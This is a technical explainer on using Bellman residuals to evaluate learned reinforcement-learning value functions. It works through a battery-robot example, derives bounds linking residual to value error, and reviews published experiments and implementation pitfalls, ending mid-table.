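# Bellman residuals as a test of learned value functions: the satisfied fraction, the mean and the maximum

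## Value functions, the Bellman equation and three summaries of its residual

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act from the rewards that follow its actions. Many of its methods learn a value function, which estimates how much reward the agent can still expect from its present situation. Controllers for robots and vehicles, game-playing programs and systems that suggest medical treatments can use these estimates to choose actions, so a wrong estimate can lead to a wrong action.

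An evaluator can rarely compare the estimated values with the true ones, because calculating the true values requires a full description of the environment and enough computing power to solve it. Backgammon, for example, has about 10²⁰ states, and Sutton and Barto (2018, *Finite Markov Decision Processes*) estimate that an exact solution would take thousands of years on the fastest computers of the time.

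Consistency is easier to check. The true values of successive situations obey the Bellman equation, which Richard Bellman developed in the 1950s. A learned function usually obeys it only approximately, and an evaluator can estimate the discrepancy, called the Bellman residual, from recorded data. *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality* (2026) calls the residual the natural verification tool for a candidate value function. In economics, *Deep Learning for Dynamic Programming with Recursive Utility Using First-order Conditions* (2026) treats it as one of two classical diagnostics for value functions learned by neural networks, because it is zero for the exact solution. Evaluators usually summarise the test with three figures: the share of recorded steps on which the equation holds within a tolerance, the mean residual and the maximum residual.

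### A robot with two battery levels

Sutton and Barto introduce the vocabulary of reinforcement learning with a robot that collects empty cans in an office. The state is the situation in which the agent acts, which for this robot is whether its battery charge is high or low. The actions are what the agent can do in that state. The robot can search for cans or wait for someone to bring one, and when its charge is low it can also return to its base to recharge. After each action, the environment returns a reward, which is a single number, and the next state.

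Sutton and Barto leave most of the quantities as symbols. For a worked example, let a step of searching earn 3, a step of waiting 1 and a step of recharging 0. Waiting doesn't change the battery level. A search that starts on a high battery leaves it high with probability 0.75 and low with probability 0.25. A search that starts on a low battery leaves it low with probability 0.5 and otherwise runs it flat. If the battery runs flat, someone has to rescue the robot and recharge it, and the reward for that step is −3 instead of 3.

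A transition records one such step as a state, action, reward and next state. For example, "low, search, −3, high" is the transition in which the gamble fails. Evaluators test a value function on held-out transitions, which were not used to train it.

A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action in each state, or the probability of each action. Under a cautious policy, the robot searches while the battery is high and waits once it is low. The rewards never stop, so their plain sum is infinite. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes the sum finite by multiplying each reward once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.8, an endless stream of rewards of 1 is worth 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 1/(1 − γ) = 5, which is also the value of waiting on a low battery under the cautious policy.

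The Q-function of a policy gives, for a state and an action, the expected discounted sum of future rewards if the agent takes that action now and follows the policy from the next step on. The first action need not be one the policy would choose. When the battery is low, for example, recharging and then resuming the cautious policy has a Q-value of 8, while the policy's own choice has a Q-value of 5, so recharging is the better action. Some methods learn a value for each state alone, which is the average of the Q-values over the actions the policy would take there.

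At least one policy does at least as well as every other policy from every state. For this robot, the best policy is to search when its battery is high and recharge when it is low.

### One equation for a fixed policy, another for the best policy

The value of an action equals the expected reward plus γ times the expected value at the next step. For a fixed policy π the Bellman equation is

Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ · Q(s′, a′) ], with a′ chosen by π in s′.

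Here s and a are the current state and action, r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and E is the average over all random outcomes. For searching on a high battery under the cautious policy, the equation gives 3 + 0.8 × (0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 5) = 10, which matches the Q-value of that action.

For the best policy the next action is whichever has the highest Q-value:

Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ], with the maximum over all actions a′ in s′.

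The right-hand side of either equation, computed with the function under test, is the Bellman backup. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as a one-step lookahead. The Bellman residual is the Q-value minus its backup:

residual(s, a) = Q(s, a) − backup(s, a).

An evaluator has to state which of the two Bellman equations a test uses, because values that exactly satisfy one can fail the other. The table gives the true Q-values of the cautious policy and of the best policy, followed by the residuals when each set of values is put into the equation for the other policy.

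| State, action | True Q, cautious policy | True Q, best policy | Cautious policy's Q in the best-policy equation | Best policy's Q in the cautious-policy equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High, search | 10 | 12.5 | −0.6 | +0.2 |
| High, wait | 9 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Low, search | 6 | 9 | −1.2 | +0.4 |
| Low, wait | 5 | 9 | −2.4 | +0.8 |
| Low, recharge | 8 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Both sets of values are correct, yet each fails the other equation on three of the five state–action pairs. The choice of equation depends on what the function is meant to estimate. If it estimates how well an existing controller will do, the fixed-policy equation applies, and the evaluator also has to state the policy. *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) studies this case. If the function estimates the best achievable behaviour, the equation with the maximum applies, as in the held-out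 test that *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes. The evaluator should also state the discount factor. The correct value of waiting on a low battery is 5 at γ = 0.8, but a test that used γ = 0.9 would compute a backup of 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5 and a residual of −0.5.

With γ below 1, exactly one function satisfies each equation at every state and action. For the fixed-policy equation it is that policy's Q-function, and for the other it is the Q-function of an optimal policy. Chen and colleagues state both results for finite sets of states and actions. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) derives the fixed-policy result, and *Is Bellman Equation Enough for Learning Control?* (2025) includes a proof of the optimal-policy result in the finite case. A function can therefore satisfy both equations everywhere only if the fixed policy is itself optimal.

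When there are infinitely many states, the result requires restricting the candidate functions, usually to bounded ones. For example, suppose that every reward is 0 and that the state is a number s, which each step multiplies by 1/γ. The true value is 0 everywhere, but V(s) = s also satisfies the Bellman equation, since γ × (s/γ) = s. Requiring boundedness excludes this second solution because it grows without limit.

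The uniqueness result requires the Bellman equation to hold for every state and action, but a test log usually omits some state–action pairs, often nearly all of them. The result does not apply if the equation holds only on the pairs in the log.

### Residual, TD error and value error

A positive residual means that the learned value is higher than the backup, which is computed from the reward and the next state's value. Suppose a learned function has the cautious policy's values right, except that it gives 9 to searching on a low battery, where the correct value is 6. The backup is still 6, so the residual is +3.

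Many papers call the residual the "Bellman error", and its sign varies between papers. Fujimoto and colleagues subtract the backup from the Q-value, as above, whereas *Statistical Complexity of Soft Bellman Residual Minimization* (2025) and *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025) subtract the Q-value from the backup. With that order, the optimistic value of 9 has a residual of −3. The sign does not affect the three summaries below, because they use only the residual's absolute size.

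The backup averages over possible next states, but a transition records only one of them. The reward plus the discounted next value from that transition is the sampled backup, and the temporal-difference error, or TD error, is the Q-value minus the sampled backup. If the robot searches on a low battery and the battery lasts, the sampled backup is 3 + 0.8 × 5 = 7 and the TD error is +2. If the battery runs flat, the sampled backup is −3 + 0.8 × 10 = 5 and the TD error is +4. The residual of +3 is the average of these two errors. *Bellman Residual Orthogonalization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states the general relation, which is that the TD error is a random variable and the Bellman error is its expectation at a given state and action. The two are equal when nothing in the environment or the policy is random.

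A paper may use the name "Bellman residual" for a TD error. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* computes its "held-out Bellman residuals" from the one next state in each transition, so they are absolute TD errors in this report's terminology.

The value error is the learned value minus the true value, and it is usually what the evaluator wants to know. Fujimoto and colleagues note that it is often impossible to measure, because the true value cannot be obtained without the underlying model of the environment. In the robot example, it can be calculated exactly. The inflated value of 9 has a value error of 9 − 6 = 3, which equals its residual because the cautious policy never searches on a low battery, so no backup uses the wrong value. The two are not always equal. If the function instead overrated waiting on a low battery by 1, the residual there would be only 0.2, so a small residual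 need not mean a small value error.

### Three summaries of one test log

A test produces one residual per transition, which is too many to read individually. The summaries below start from the absolute residuals because signed residuals would cancel in an average, so errors of +20 and −20 would look like perfect agreement.

The satisfied fraction is the share of test transitions whose absolute residual is at most the tolerance, which is the largest absolute residual that the evaluator accepts as satisfying the Bellman equation. The mean residual is the average absolute residual over the test transitions. The sampled maximum is the largest absolute residual among them. It can never exceed the true maximum, which is the largest absolute residual over all states and actions, tested or not.

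Many papers average the squared residuals instead. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* reports a mean squared residual for each stage of the task, and Fujimoto and colleagues use the mean square in their main comparisons because it is common practice. The square root of this average, the root mean square, is in the same units as the rewards, so it can be compared with the other figures.

For example, an evaluator might have a log of 10,000 held-out transitions from a deterministic environment under a deterministic policy, so that each transition gives its residual exactly. The absolute residual is 0.01 on 9,990 of them and 20 on the other 10. The evaluator has set the tolerance at 0.05.

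| Summary | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied fraction | 9,990 / 10,000 | 99.9% |
| Mean residual | (9,990 × 0.01 + 10 × 20) / 10,000 | about 0.03 |
| Root mean square | √((9,990 × 0.01² + 10 × 20²) / 10,000) | about 0.63 |
| Sampled maximum | largest single entry | 20 |

All four results correctly describe the same log. The sampled maximum is about 670 times the mean. The ten bad transitions make up 0.1% of the log, but they contribute two thirds of the sum used to compute the mean (200 of 299.9) and almost all of the sum of squares. Without them, the mean residual and the sampled maximum would both be 0.01.

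The satisfied fraction does not depend on how far the ten exceed the tolerance. It would still be 99.9% if their residuals were 0.06 or 20,000. It is also 99.9% for any tolerance from 0.01 up to just below 20, and zero for any tolerance under 0.01.

The mean has a different weakness, which is that it cannot distinguish many small residuals from a few large ones. A second value function with an absolute residual of 0.03 on each of the 10,000 transitions would have almost the same mean residual as the first, but its satisfied fraction would be 100% and its sampled maximum would be 0.03.

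The figures also have to be judged against the scale of the task's values. The can-collecting robot's true values never exceed 12.5, so a residual of 20 would be larger than any return the robot could expect. In a task whose values run into the tens of thousands, the same residual might not matter.

Suppose a developer presents these four numbers and proposes using the value function to control a machine. The ten transitions might come from a part of the environment that the machine will never enter again, or from the last moments before a collision. What can we conclude about the value function from the log?

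## How residuals become value error

An evaluator who has the log of 10,000 transitions knows the residuals but wants to know the value error. An exact equation relates the two. It shows how a badly wrong value function can have small residuals, and it leads to bounds on the value error in terms of the maximum or mean residual.

### From residual to value error

Let Qπ be the true Q-function of the policy under evaluation, and let error(s, a) be the value error, so that Q(s, a) = Qπ(s, a) + error(s, a). The backup of the learned function is then

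backup(s, a) = E[ r + γ · Qπ(s′, a′) ] + γ · E[ error(s′, a′) ].

The true function satisfies the Bellman equation, so the first term on the right equals Qπ(s, a). Subtracting the backup from Q(s, a) leaves

residual(s, a) = error(s, a) − γ · E[ error(s′, a′) ].

The residual is the value error at the current step minus γ times the expected value error at the next step. The earlier function for the can-collecting robot overrates waiting on a low battery by 1 and otherwise matches the cautious policy's values. Its residuals at γ = 0.8 are as follows.

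| State, action | Value error | Expected value error at the next step | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, search | 0 | 0.25 | −0.2 |
| High, wait | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Low, search | 0 | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| Low, wait | 1 | 1 | +0.2 |
| Low, recharge | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Searching on a low battery has the largest residual even though its value is correct, because the backup for searching uses the wrong value of waiting. An evaluator who finds a large residual should therefore check the value at the next step as well as the value at the transition itself.

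The equation also works in the other direction. Moving the last term to the other side gives error(s, a) = residual(s, a) + γ · E[ error(s′, a′) ]. The same substitution applies to the error at the next step, then to the one after it, and so on:

error(s, a) = E[ residual₀ + γ · residual₁ + γ² · residual₂ + … ].

Here residualₜ is the residual at the state and action that the policy reaches after t steps. After n substitutions, the remainder is γⁿ times the expected value error n steps ahead. If the errors are bounded, this remainder goes to zero as n grows, so the value error is the discounted sum of expected residuals along the policy's path. Fujimoto and colleagues point out that this is the formula for a Q-function with the residual in place of the reward.

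In the robot example, the discounted residuals add up to the value error. Under the cautious policy, waiting on a low battery repeats forever, so its residual of 0.2 adds up to an error of 0.2/(1 − 0.8) = 1. For searching on a low battery, the residual of −0.4 and the discounted later residuals add up to zero, so the value error is zero.

At γ = 0.99, a residual 100 steps ahead counts for 37% of its size, and one 500 steps ahead counts for less than 1%. The weights of all steps add up to 1/(1 − γ) = 100. The sum of weighted residuals includes every state and action the policy would reach, so if some are missing from the log, the values can be far from correct even when every logged residual is zero.

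### Errors that cancel

If neighbouring values are wrong in the same direction, most of the error cancels when the residual is computed. At γ = 0.99, a Q-function that is 1 too high everywhere has a residual of 1 − 0.99 × 1 = 0.01, and one that is 100 too high everywhere has a residual of 1.

Fujimoto and colleagues compare such functions with one whose errors have random signs. Suppose that each value is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low, and that every step leads to one particular new state. The absolute residual is 0.01 when two successive errors have the same sign and 1.99 when they have opposite signs, so it averages 1.

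| Q-function, γ = 0.99 | Absolute value error | Mean residual |
|---|---|---|
| 1 too high everywhere | 1 | 0.01 |
| 1 too high or 1 too low at random | 1 | 1 |
| 100 too high everywhere | 100 | 1 |

The first two functions are equally accurate, but their mean residuals differ by a factor of 100. The last two have the same mean residual, although one is 100 times less accurate than the other. A less accurate function can even have a smaller mean residual. A function that is 1,000 too high everywhere has a residual of 10, whereas one with random errors of ±19.9 has a mean residual of 19.9. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that such pairs exist in every environment, with arbitrarily large gaps.

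The residuals in these examples cover every state and action, so the value errors do not depend on missing data. A constant offset does not affect a controller that only picks the action with the highest value, because it leaves the ranking of the actions unchanged. The offset is harmful when someone reads the value as a forecast, for example by comparing it with a fixed safety limit.

Episodes that end allow a better check. No value follows the last step, so its backup is just the expected reward, and the residual equals the value error. For the function that is 100 too high, the residual is 100 on the last transition and 1 on each earlier one. In an episode of 1,000 steps, that one transition raises the mean residual only from 1 to about 1.1, so an evaluator should look at final transitions separately.

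### The range of the largest value error

Let R be the true maximum of the absolute residual, and let E be the largest absolute value error, both over all states and actions. The residual is a value error minus γ times an average of value errors, so R can be at most E + γE. Conversely, a value error is a residual plus γ times an average of value errors, so E can be at most R + γE. Rearranging the two inequalities gives

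R / (1 + γ) ≤ E ≤ R / (1 − γ).

The lower end stays close to half the maximum residual, while the upper end grows without limit as γ approaches 1.

| γ | Smallest possible E when R = 1 | Largest possible E when R = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.56 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 0.53 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 0.503 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 0.500 | 1,000 |
| 0.9999 | 0.500 | 10,000 |

The lower rows describe current practice. Fujimoto and colleagues use γ = 0.99. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) uses 0.999 for its hardest simulated robot tasks, and *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (Xu, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) uses 0.9999 for tasks of up to 5,000 steps.

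The range can't be narrowed without further information, because some cases reach each end. A constant offset reaches the upper end. A loop of two states reaches the lower end if one value is too high and the other too low by the same amount. The robot example also reaches the upper end. If the best policy's values are used as estimates for the cautious policy, the largest residual is 0.8, so the upper end is 0.8/(1 − 0.8) = 4. The largest value error is also 4, since waiting on a low battery gets 9 instead of 5.

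A test log gives only the sampled maximum, which may be smaller than the true maximum R, but it still gives a valid lower bound on the largest value error. In the log of 10,000 transitions, the sampled maximum was 20, so at γ = 0.99 the largest value error is at least 20/1.99, or about 10. Because that environment and policy were deterministic, either the value at the transition with the residual of 20 or the value at the next step must be wrong by at least 10. The corresponding upper bound, 20/0.01 = 2,000, is guaranteed only if no untested state and action had a residual above 20.

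The range also holds for the best-policy equation, although the exact identity changes. The last term becomes γ times the expected difference between the highest learned value and the highest true value in the next state, and these two maxima can belong to different actions. That difference never exceeds E, which is all that the two inequalities need. For example, the cautious policy's values have a largest residual of 2.4 in the best-policy equation, so the range is 1.3 to 12. Their largest value error is 4. (The reward that a controller loses by acting on such values obeys a separate bound.)

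### When the range holds for averages

The same range holds for the mean residual in two common cases, but not in general. One is an average over a stationary distribution, a set of weights on states and actions that stays the same after one more step of the policy. The robot's best policy has such a distribution, with 80% of steps spent searching on a high battery and 20% recharging. After one more step, the share on a high battery is still 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 1 = 80%. With these weights, the mean absolute residual M is the same at every later step, so the mean absolute value error is at most M × (1 + γ + γ² + …) = M/(1 − γ). The lower bound M/(1 + γ) follows in the same way.

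The other case is the plain average over one complete trajectory in a deterministic environment. A residual at step k contributes to the value error at step k with weight 1, at the step before with weight γ, at the step before that with weight γ², and so on. The weights sum to at most 1/(1 − γ), so the mean value error is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the mean residual. In a random environment, this bound holds for expected totals over complete episodes, but a single episode can violate it. If the log of 10,000 transitions had been one complete trajectory, its mean residual of 0.03 would put the mean value error between 0.015 and 3 at γ = 0.99.

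The range can fail for a third kind of average, common in theoretical work, that starts from the initial states and weights the t-th step of an episode in proportion to γᵗ, so later steps count for less. Fujimoto and colleagues state the range for this average, but in two places their proof replaces an average taken after further steps of the policy with the original average. That replacement is valid if the distribution is stationary, but the proposition does not require this, and the distribution of discounted visits from a start state is usually not stationary.

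A simple chain shows that the mean value error can be many times the mean residual. Suppose the policy moves through states 0, 1, 2 and so on, and the only non-zero residual is at step k and has size 1. The value error at each step t up to k is then γ^(k−t), and the mean weights that step in proportion to γᵗ. Each of the k + 1 steps from 0 to k therefore contributes the same amount to the mean value error, proportional to γᵏ. The mean residual contains only one such contribution, from step k, so the mean value error is k + 1 times the mean residual for any discount factor.

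| Position k of the only residual, γ = 0.99 | Ratio under start-weighted discounted visits | Ratio under the plain trajectory average |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10 | 9.6 |
| 99 | 100 | 63 |
| 499 | 500 | 99 |

The discounted average exceeds the supposed limit of 100 at γ = 0.99 as soon as k reaches 100, and the ratio grows without limit as chains get longer. The lower end hardly changes, since the factor only drops from 1/(1 + γ) to 1/2. A start-weighted discounted mean, divided by 1 − γ, still limits the mean absolute value error at the start of the episode, which is often what people want to know when they ask how well a policy will do.

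### Three training methods on the same data

These examples leave open whether ordinary training produces errors that cancel. Fujimoto and colleagues tested this in 2022 on five simulated bodies that learn to walk or run. For each task they took a fixed expert policy, let it collect one million transitions, and trained value functions for that policy with three methods:

- Bellman residual minimisation makes the squared TD errors on the training data as small as possible. It can change the value at the current step and the value at the next step.
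- Fitted Q-evaluation uses the same squared difference but takes the next value from a slowly updated copy of the function. Each update treats that copy as fixed and changes only the current value.
- Monte Carlo regression fits the function to the discounted rewards that actually followed each transition, without using the Bellman equation.

The simulator and the policy were deterministic, so each TD error was also the residual. The researchers obtained the true values by resetting the simulator to each test state and action and running the policy for 1,000 steps. They divided the value error by the task's average true value, so 0.10 means an error of 10% of that average.

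Residual minimisation gave the lowest residuals, followed by fitted Q-evaluation and then Monte Carlo regression. It also typically gave the highest value errors. The final figures for the two methods that use the Bellman equation were:

| Task | Mean squared residual, residual minimisation | Mean squared residual, fitted Q-evaluation | Value error, residual minimisation | Value error, fitted Q-evaluation |
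|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.96 | 38.96 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Hopper | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Walker2d | under 0.01 | 0.05 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |
| Ant | 2.54 | 37.95 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Humanoid | 1.11 | 45.58 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

On Humanoid, fitted Q-evaluation had 41 times the mean squared residual of the other method but a third of its value error. Ant showed a milder reversal. On Hopper, the function with the larger residual also had the larger value error, and the remaining two tasks were ties at this precision. The experiment doesn't show that a low residual is a bad sign, only that a 40-fold difference in mean squared residual between two methods may not indicate which function is more accurate. The overall ordering stayed the same when the researchers used absolute instead of squared residuals, 50,000 training transitions instead of a million, training data instead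 of held-out data, or ten times as many training steps.

A dataset of a million transitions can still omit some that matter, so the researchers also trained each method on a single complete trajectory of 1,000 steps, which included every transition that mattered. Each entry below gives the mean residual followed by the mean value error, both absolute and in the task's units.

| Task | Residual minimisation | Fitted Q-evaluation | Monte Carlo regression |
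|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.41, 23.39 | 0.76, 8.89 | 2.76, 2.75 |
| Hopper | 0.07, 5.54 | 0.12, 1.13 | 0.36, 0.50 |
| Walker2d | 0.16, 8.87 | 0.16, 1.92 | 0.19, 0.29 |
| Ant | 0.42, 16.02 | 0.20, 0.33 | 0.14, 0.15 |
| Humanoid | 0.12, 4.50 | 0.33, 0.30 | 0.09, 0.06 |

These are plain averages over complete trajectories, so the ratio of value error to residual must lie between 0.503 and 100 despite the gap in the proof. The ratio was between 38 and 77 with residual minimisation, and between 0.7 and 1.5 with Monte Carlo regression. It was higher with residual minimisation because that method left long stretches of the trajectory with value errors of similar size and the same sign, as plots of the individual transitions show. As before, a lower residual did not always come with a higher value error. On Ant, the method with the highest residual also had the highest value error, and on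 Humanoid, Monte Carlo regression had the lowest residual and the lowest value error.

The mean residual was more informative among functions trained by the same method. Fujimoto and colleagues trained 60 functions with each of the two Bellman-based methods, using data with different amounts of action noise, and tested them on transitions from the expert policy. For residual minimisation, the correlation between mean residual and mean value error was between 0.74 and 0.99 on the five tasks. For fitted Q-evaluation, after the researchers removed the 30% of functions with the largest residuals, it was between 0.72 and 0.81 on four tasks but only 0.11 on Humanoid. A likely reason for the high correlations is that functions trained by the same method have similar biases, so the ratio of value error to residual varies less.

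### Small residuals over a long horizon

The ratio also depends on how many steps separate a state from the end of the task. Park and colleagues isolated this effect in a task called combination-lock, which has H states in a fixed order and two actions in each. The correct action moves the agent to the next state, and the wrong one sends it back to the first. Every step gives a reward of -1 until the agent reaches the goal. With no discounting, the true value of a correct action is therefore minus the number of steps remaining.

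The researchers trained two versions of DQN, a standard method for learning Q-functions with a neural network, on tasks with 256 to 4,096 states. The one-step version computes its target from one reward and the learned value of the next state. The 64-step version adds up 64 rewards before it uses a learned value, so the longest task requires a chain of 64 backups instead of 4,096. Each version had training data that covered its task evenly, and the environment was deterministic, so neither missing transitions nor noisy samples can explain the result.

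The two versions had similar TD errors, but the one-step version had much larger value errors, and its success rate fell faster as the task grew longer. Within an episode, the value errors grew with the distance from the goal, as the unrolled identity predicts. Larger networks, lower learning rates and slower updates of the target copy helped little or not at all. However, the TD errors are training losses, and the 64-step version's loss measures a discrepancy over 64 steps, so similar TD errors do not mean that the two functions had similar one-step residuals.

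Xu and colleagues returned to the task in 2026 and described the growth more explicitly. In a deterministic chain with no discounting and a known final value, the value error is exactly the sum of all the remaining residuals. Independent residuals that average zero partly cancel, so the typical error grows with the square root of the number of steps, while residuals that all have the same sign add up in full. The table shows both cases for residuals of size 0.01.

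| Signs of the residuals | Value error at the start, 512 steps | Value error at the start, 4,096 steps | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random and independent | about 0.23 | about 0.64 | 2.8 times |
| All the same | 5.1 | 41 | 8 times |

Residuals can all have the same sign in ordinary training. For example, if all rewards are negative and the network pulls its values towards zero, every residual is positive. But negatively correlated residuals can cancel more fully than random ones.

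In the experiment, the value error of one-step training grew by three orders of magnitude between 512 and 4,096 states, far more than either rule predicts for a chain eight times as long. The residuals must also have become larger, or more uniform in sign, as the task grew. The published comparison plots only value errors, so it does not distinguish between these explanations. It confirms that one-step training deteriorates sharply on long tasks, but not that the error follows the square-root rule.

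Discounting limits how much residuals accumulate into value error. For independent residuals, Xu and colleagues' formula levels off at 1/√(1 − γ²) times the typical residual, which is about 7 at γ = 0.99 and about 71 at γ = 0.9999. For residuals with a constant sign, the factors are 100 and 10,000. An evaluator who knows only the absolute residuals cannot tell which factor applies, so it is worth keeping the signs and checking whether they persist along a trajectory.

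With longer backups, error accumulates through fewer of them. *Chunk-Guided Q-Learning* (2026) analyses methods that treat h consecutive actions as a single decision and gives an accumulation factor of 1/(1 − γʰ) instead of 1/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99 and h = 10, the factor falls from 100 to about 10.5. The value error becomes smaller only if the ten-step residual has grown by a smaller factor than this reduction. A function that is 100 too high everywhere has a one-step residual of 1 and a ten-step residual of about 9.6, so the bound is 100 in both cases.

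The larger residual helps in a test because it makes a shared bias visible. An evaluator can subtract from Q(s, a) the discounted rewards of the next n steps plus γⁿ times the learned value at the end of them. For a function that is 1 too high everywhere, this difference is 0.01 for n = 1, 0.63 for n = 100 and 0.99 for n = 500. However, the policy under evaluation must have chosen every action after the first. When Xu and colleagues replaced a few recorded actions with wrong ones, so that 12% of the 64-step sequences contained at least one, the values from 64-step training diverged, while one-step training was unaffected.

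## Computing the residual of each transition

An evaluator computes each residual from a recorded transition, and the result depends on several settings in the test program. In a random environment, it also depends on which next state followed, so even the true Q-function can appear to violate the Bellman equation.

### How the settings change one result

Suppose the can-collecting robot searches on a low battery, earns a reward of 3, and its battery stays low. For a low battery, the value function being tested assigns 9 to searching, 5 to waiting and 8 to recharging. The discount factor γ is 0.8. The first row of the table uses the cautious policy, under which the robot waits next. Each later row changes one setting.

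| Setting | Sampled backup | TD error |
|---|---|---|
| Next action of the cautious policy (wait) | 3 + 0.8 × 5 = 7 | +2 |
| Next action from the log, here recharging | 3 + 0.8 × 8 = 9.4 | −0.4 |
| Average over a policy that waits or recharges with equal probability | 3 + 0.8 × 6.5 = 8.2 | +0.8 |
| Next action with the highest value, here searching | 3 + 0.8 × 9 = 10.2 | −1.2 |
| Next value from a delayed copy that gives waiting 4 | 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 6.2 | +2.8 |
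| Transition marked as the end of the task | 3 | +6 |
| Reward clipped to between −1 and 1 | 1 + 0.8 × 5 = 5 | +4 |
| Reward divided by 10, values unchanged | 0.3 + 0.8 × 5 = 4.3 | +4.7 |

At a tolerance of 0.5, this transition would pass only with the logged next action.

The choice of Bellman equation determines whether the next action is the policy's own or the one with the highest value. For the fixed-policy equation, the logged next action is suitable only if the policy under evaluation collected the data, because otherwise the test checks the value of a different policy. If the policy is random, the program can sample one next action or average over all of them. For the policy that waits or recharges, a sampled action gives a TD error of +2 or −0.4, while the average gives +0.8 without the sampling noise. With continuous actions, such as steering angles, the program can't list every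 action. It can still estimate the average from many samples, but a search for the highest-valued action may miss it and make the backup too low.

DQN and fitted Q-evaluation train against a delayed copy of the value function, so the training loss compares the current function with the backup of an older one. In *Revisiting Bellman Errors for Offline Model Selection*, Zitovsky, de Marchi and colleagues (2023) call this a fixed-target error. A variable-target error compares a function with its own backup, and only this error measures whether the function satisfies the Bellman equation. For example, suppose training starts with a value of 0 for waiting on a low battery and fits every target exactly. After one update, the value is 1 and the training loss is zero. The function's own backup is now 1 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8, so its residual is −0.8, and the true value is 5. An evaluator should therefore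 compute both values with the network under test rather than take the residual from the training log.

### Endings, time limits and reward scales

At a real ending, such as a walking robot's fall, the backup is just the reward. Many logs also contain episodes that were cut off only because data collection had a time limit. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that if the task itself has no time limit, the backup at the cutoff must still include the value of the next state. They say it is a common mistake to treat the cutoff as a real ending.

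Treating the end of a recording as a real ending adds γ times the next value to the TD error. For example, waiting on a low battery has a correct value of 5, but if the recording stops after that step, the program subtracts only the reward and gets a TD error of 5 − 1 = 4. When values run into the hundreds, one such transition per episode can determine the sampled maximum. The opposite mistake is to add a next value after a real ending. The backup then includes the network's output for a state in which no training transition began.

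A log therefore needs separate flags for real endings and time limits. *Learning to Locomote* (2020), a study of design choices in simulated walking tasks, notes that practitioners often overlook the treatment of time limits or leave it undocumented. This treatment matters in Fujimoto and colleagues' experiments, where HalfCheetah episodes end only at the time limit, whereas Ant, Hopper, Walker2d and Humanoid episodes can also reach a real ending.

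Some tasks do end at a fixed time, like a game with a clock. The backup at the limit is then just the reward, but the value function needs the remaining time as an input, because the same observation has different correct values early and late in the episode. Pardo and colleagues trained agents to balance a pendulum for at most 1,000 steps. The agent that received the remaining time learned values that declined towards the end, while the other slowly learned a constant average. A constant value has a large residual at the last step, and further training can't remove it without making other residuals larger.

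Reward scales cause a simpler problem. If training divided every reward by 10, the learned values are also ten times smaller. The evaluator can divide the test rewards by 10 and use a smaller tolerance, or multiply the values by 10 and test in the original units. If the rewards and values are on different scales, the residual is meaningless, like the +4.7 in the table. Clipping can't be reversed by rescaling, because rewards of 3 and 30 both become 1. A function trained on clipped rewards estimates their sum, so its test has to use clipped rewards too, and small residuals are then no evidence about the original returns.

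Libraries build many of these choices into their code. The May 2024 code of d3rlpy, an open-source library for learning from recorded data, included a TD-error evaluator. For each transition, the evaluator uses the same function to compute the value of the recorded action and the value of the current policy's action in the next state. It omits the second value if the transition has a terminal flag, and it rescales the reward if the training algorithm did. It returns the mean squared TD error.

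The documentation's formula takes the maximum over next actions, but the code uses the policy's action. These agree if the policy always picks the action with the highest value, and may differ if a separate network picks the actions. By default the evaluator uses the training data, so the user must supply other episodes for a held-out test. It returns only the mean squared TD error, so computing the satisfied fraction or the sampled maximum requires modifying it to keep the individual errors. In a random environment, the true Q-function can also have large TD errors, so it is unsafe to interpret a large TD error as a sign of overfitting, as the documentation does.

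### Why the true Q-function has TD errors

The TD error is the residual plus the noise in the sampled backup:

TD error = residual + (backup − sampled backup).

For a given state and action, the term in brackets averages zero. When both sides are squared and averaged, the cross term disappears and leaves

mean squared TD error = mean squared residual + mean variance of the sampled backup.

Feng, Li and Liu (*A Kernel Loss for Solving the Bellman Equation*, 2019) and Zitovsky and colleagues state this relation. With a larger log, the sum can be estimated more precisely, but the variance remains part of it.

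For the robot's search on a low battery, the true value is 6 but the sampled backup is always 7 or 5, so the TD error is −1 or +1 and never close to zero. For the inflated value of 9, the two possible errors are +2 and +4. Their mean square is 10, which is the squared residual (3² = 9) plus the variance of the backup (1).

This noise distorts all three summaries. Suppose the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and the evaluator sets a tolerance of 0.1. The table compares the true Q-function with two functions that have the same residual on every transition.

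| Residual on every transition | Satisfied fraction | Mean absolute TD error | Typical largest absolute TD error in 10,000 transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (true Q-function) | 8.0% | 0.80 | 4.0 |
| 0.5 | 7.0% | 0.90 | 4.3 |
| 1 | 4.8% | 1.17 | 4.8 |

A residual of 0.5 is five times the tolerance, but it lowers the satisfied fraction by only one percentage point. An evaluator who saw only the first row would probably reject a perfect function. A wider tolerance would let the function pass, but would also accept larger real residuals.

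Noise can also reverse a comparison between two value functions, because its variance depends on the function being tested. For example, in an undiscounted two-step episode, the first step earns nothing and leads to state A or B with equal probability. The second step earns 1 from A and −1 from B. The correct values are 0 at the start, 1 in A and −1 in B.

| Values at the start, in A and in B | Mean squared residual | Mean variance of the sampled backup | Mean squared TD error |
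|---|---|---|---|
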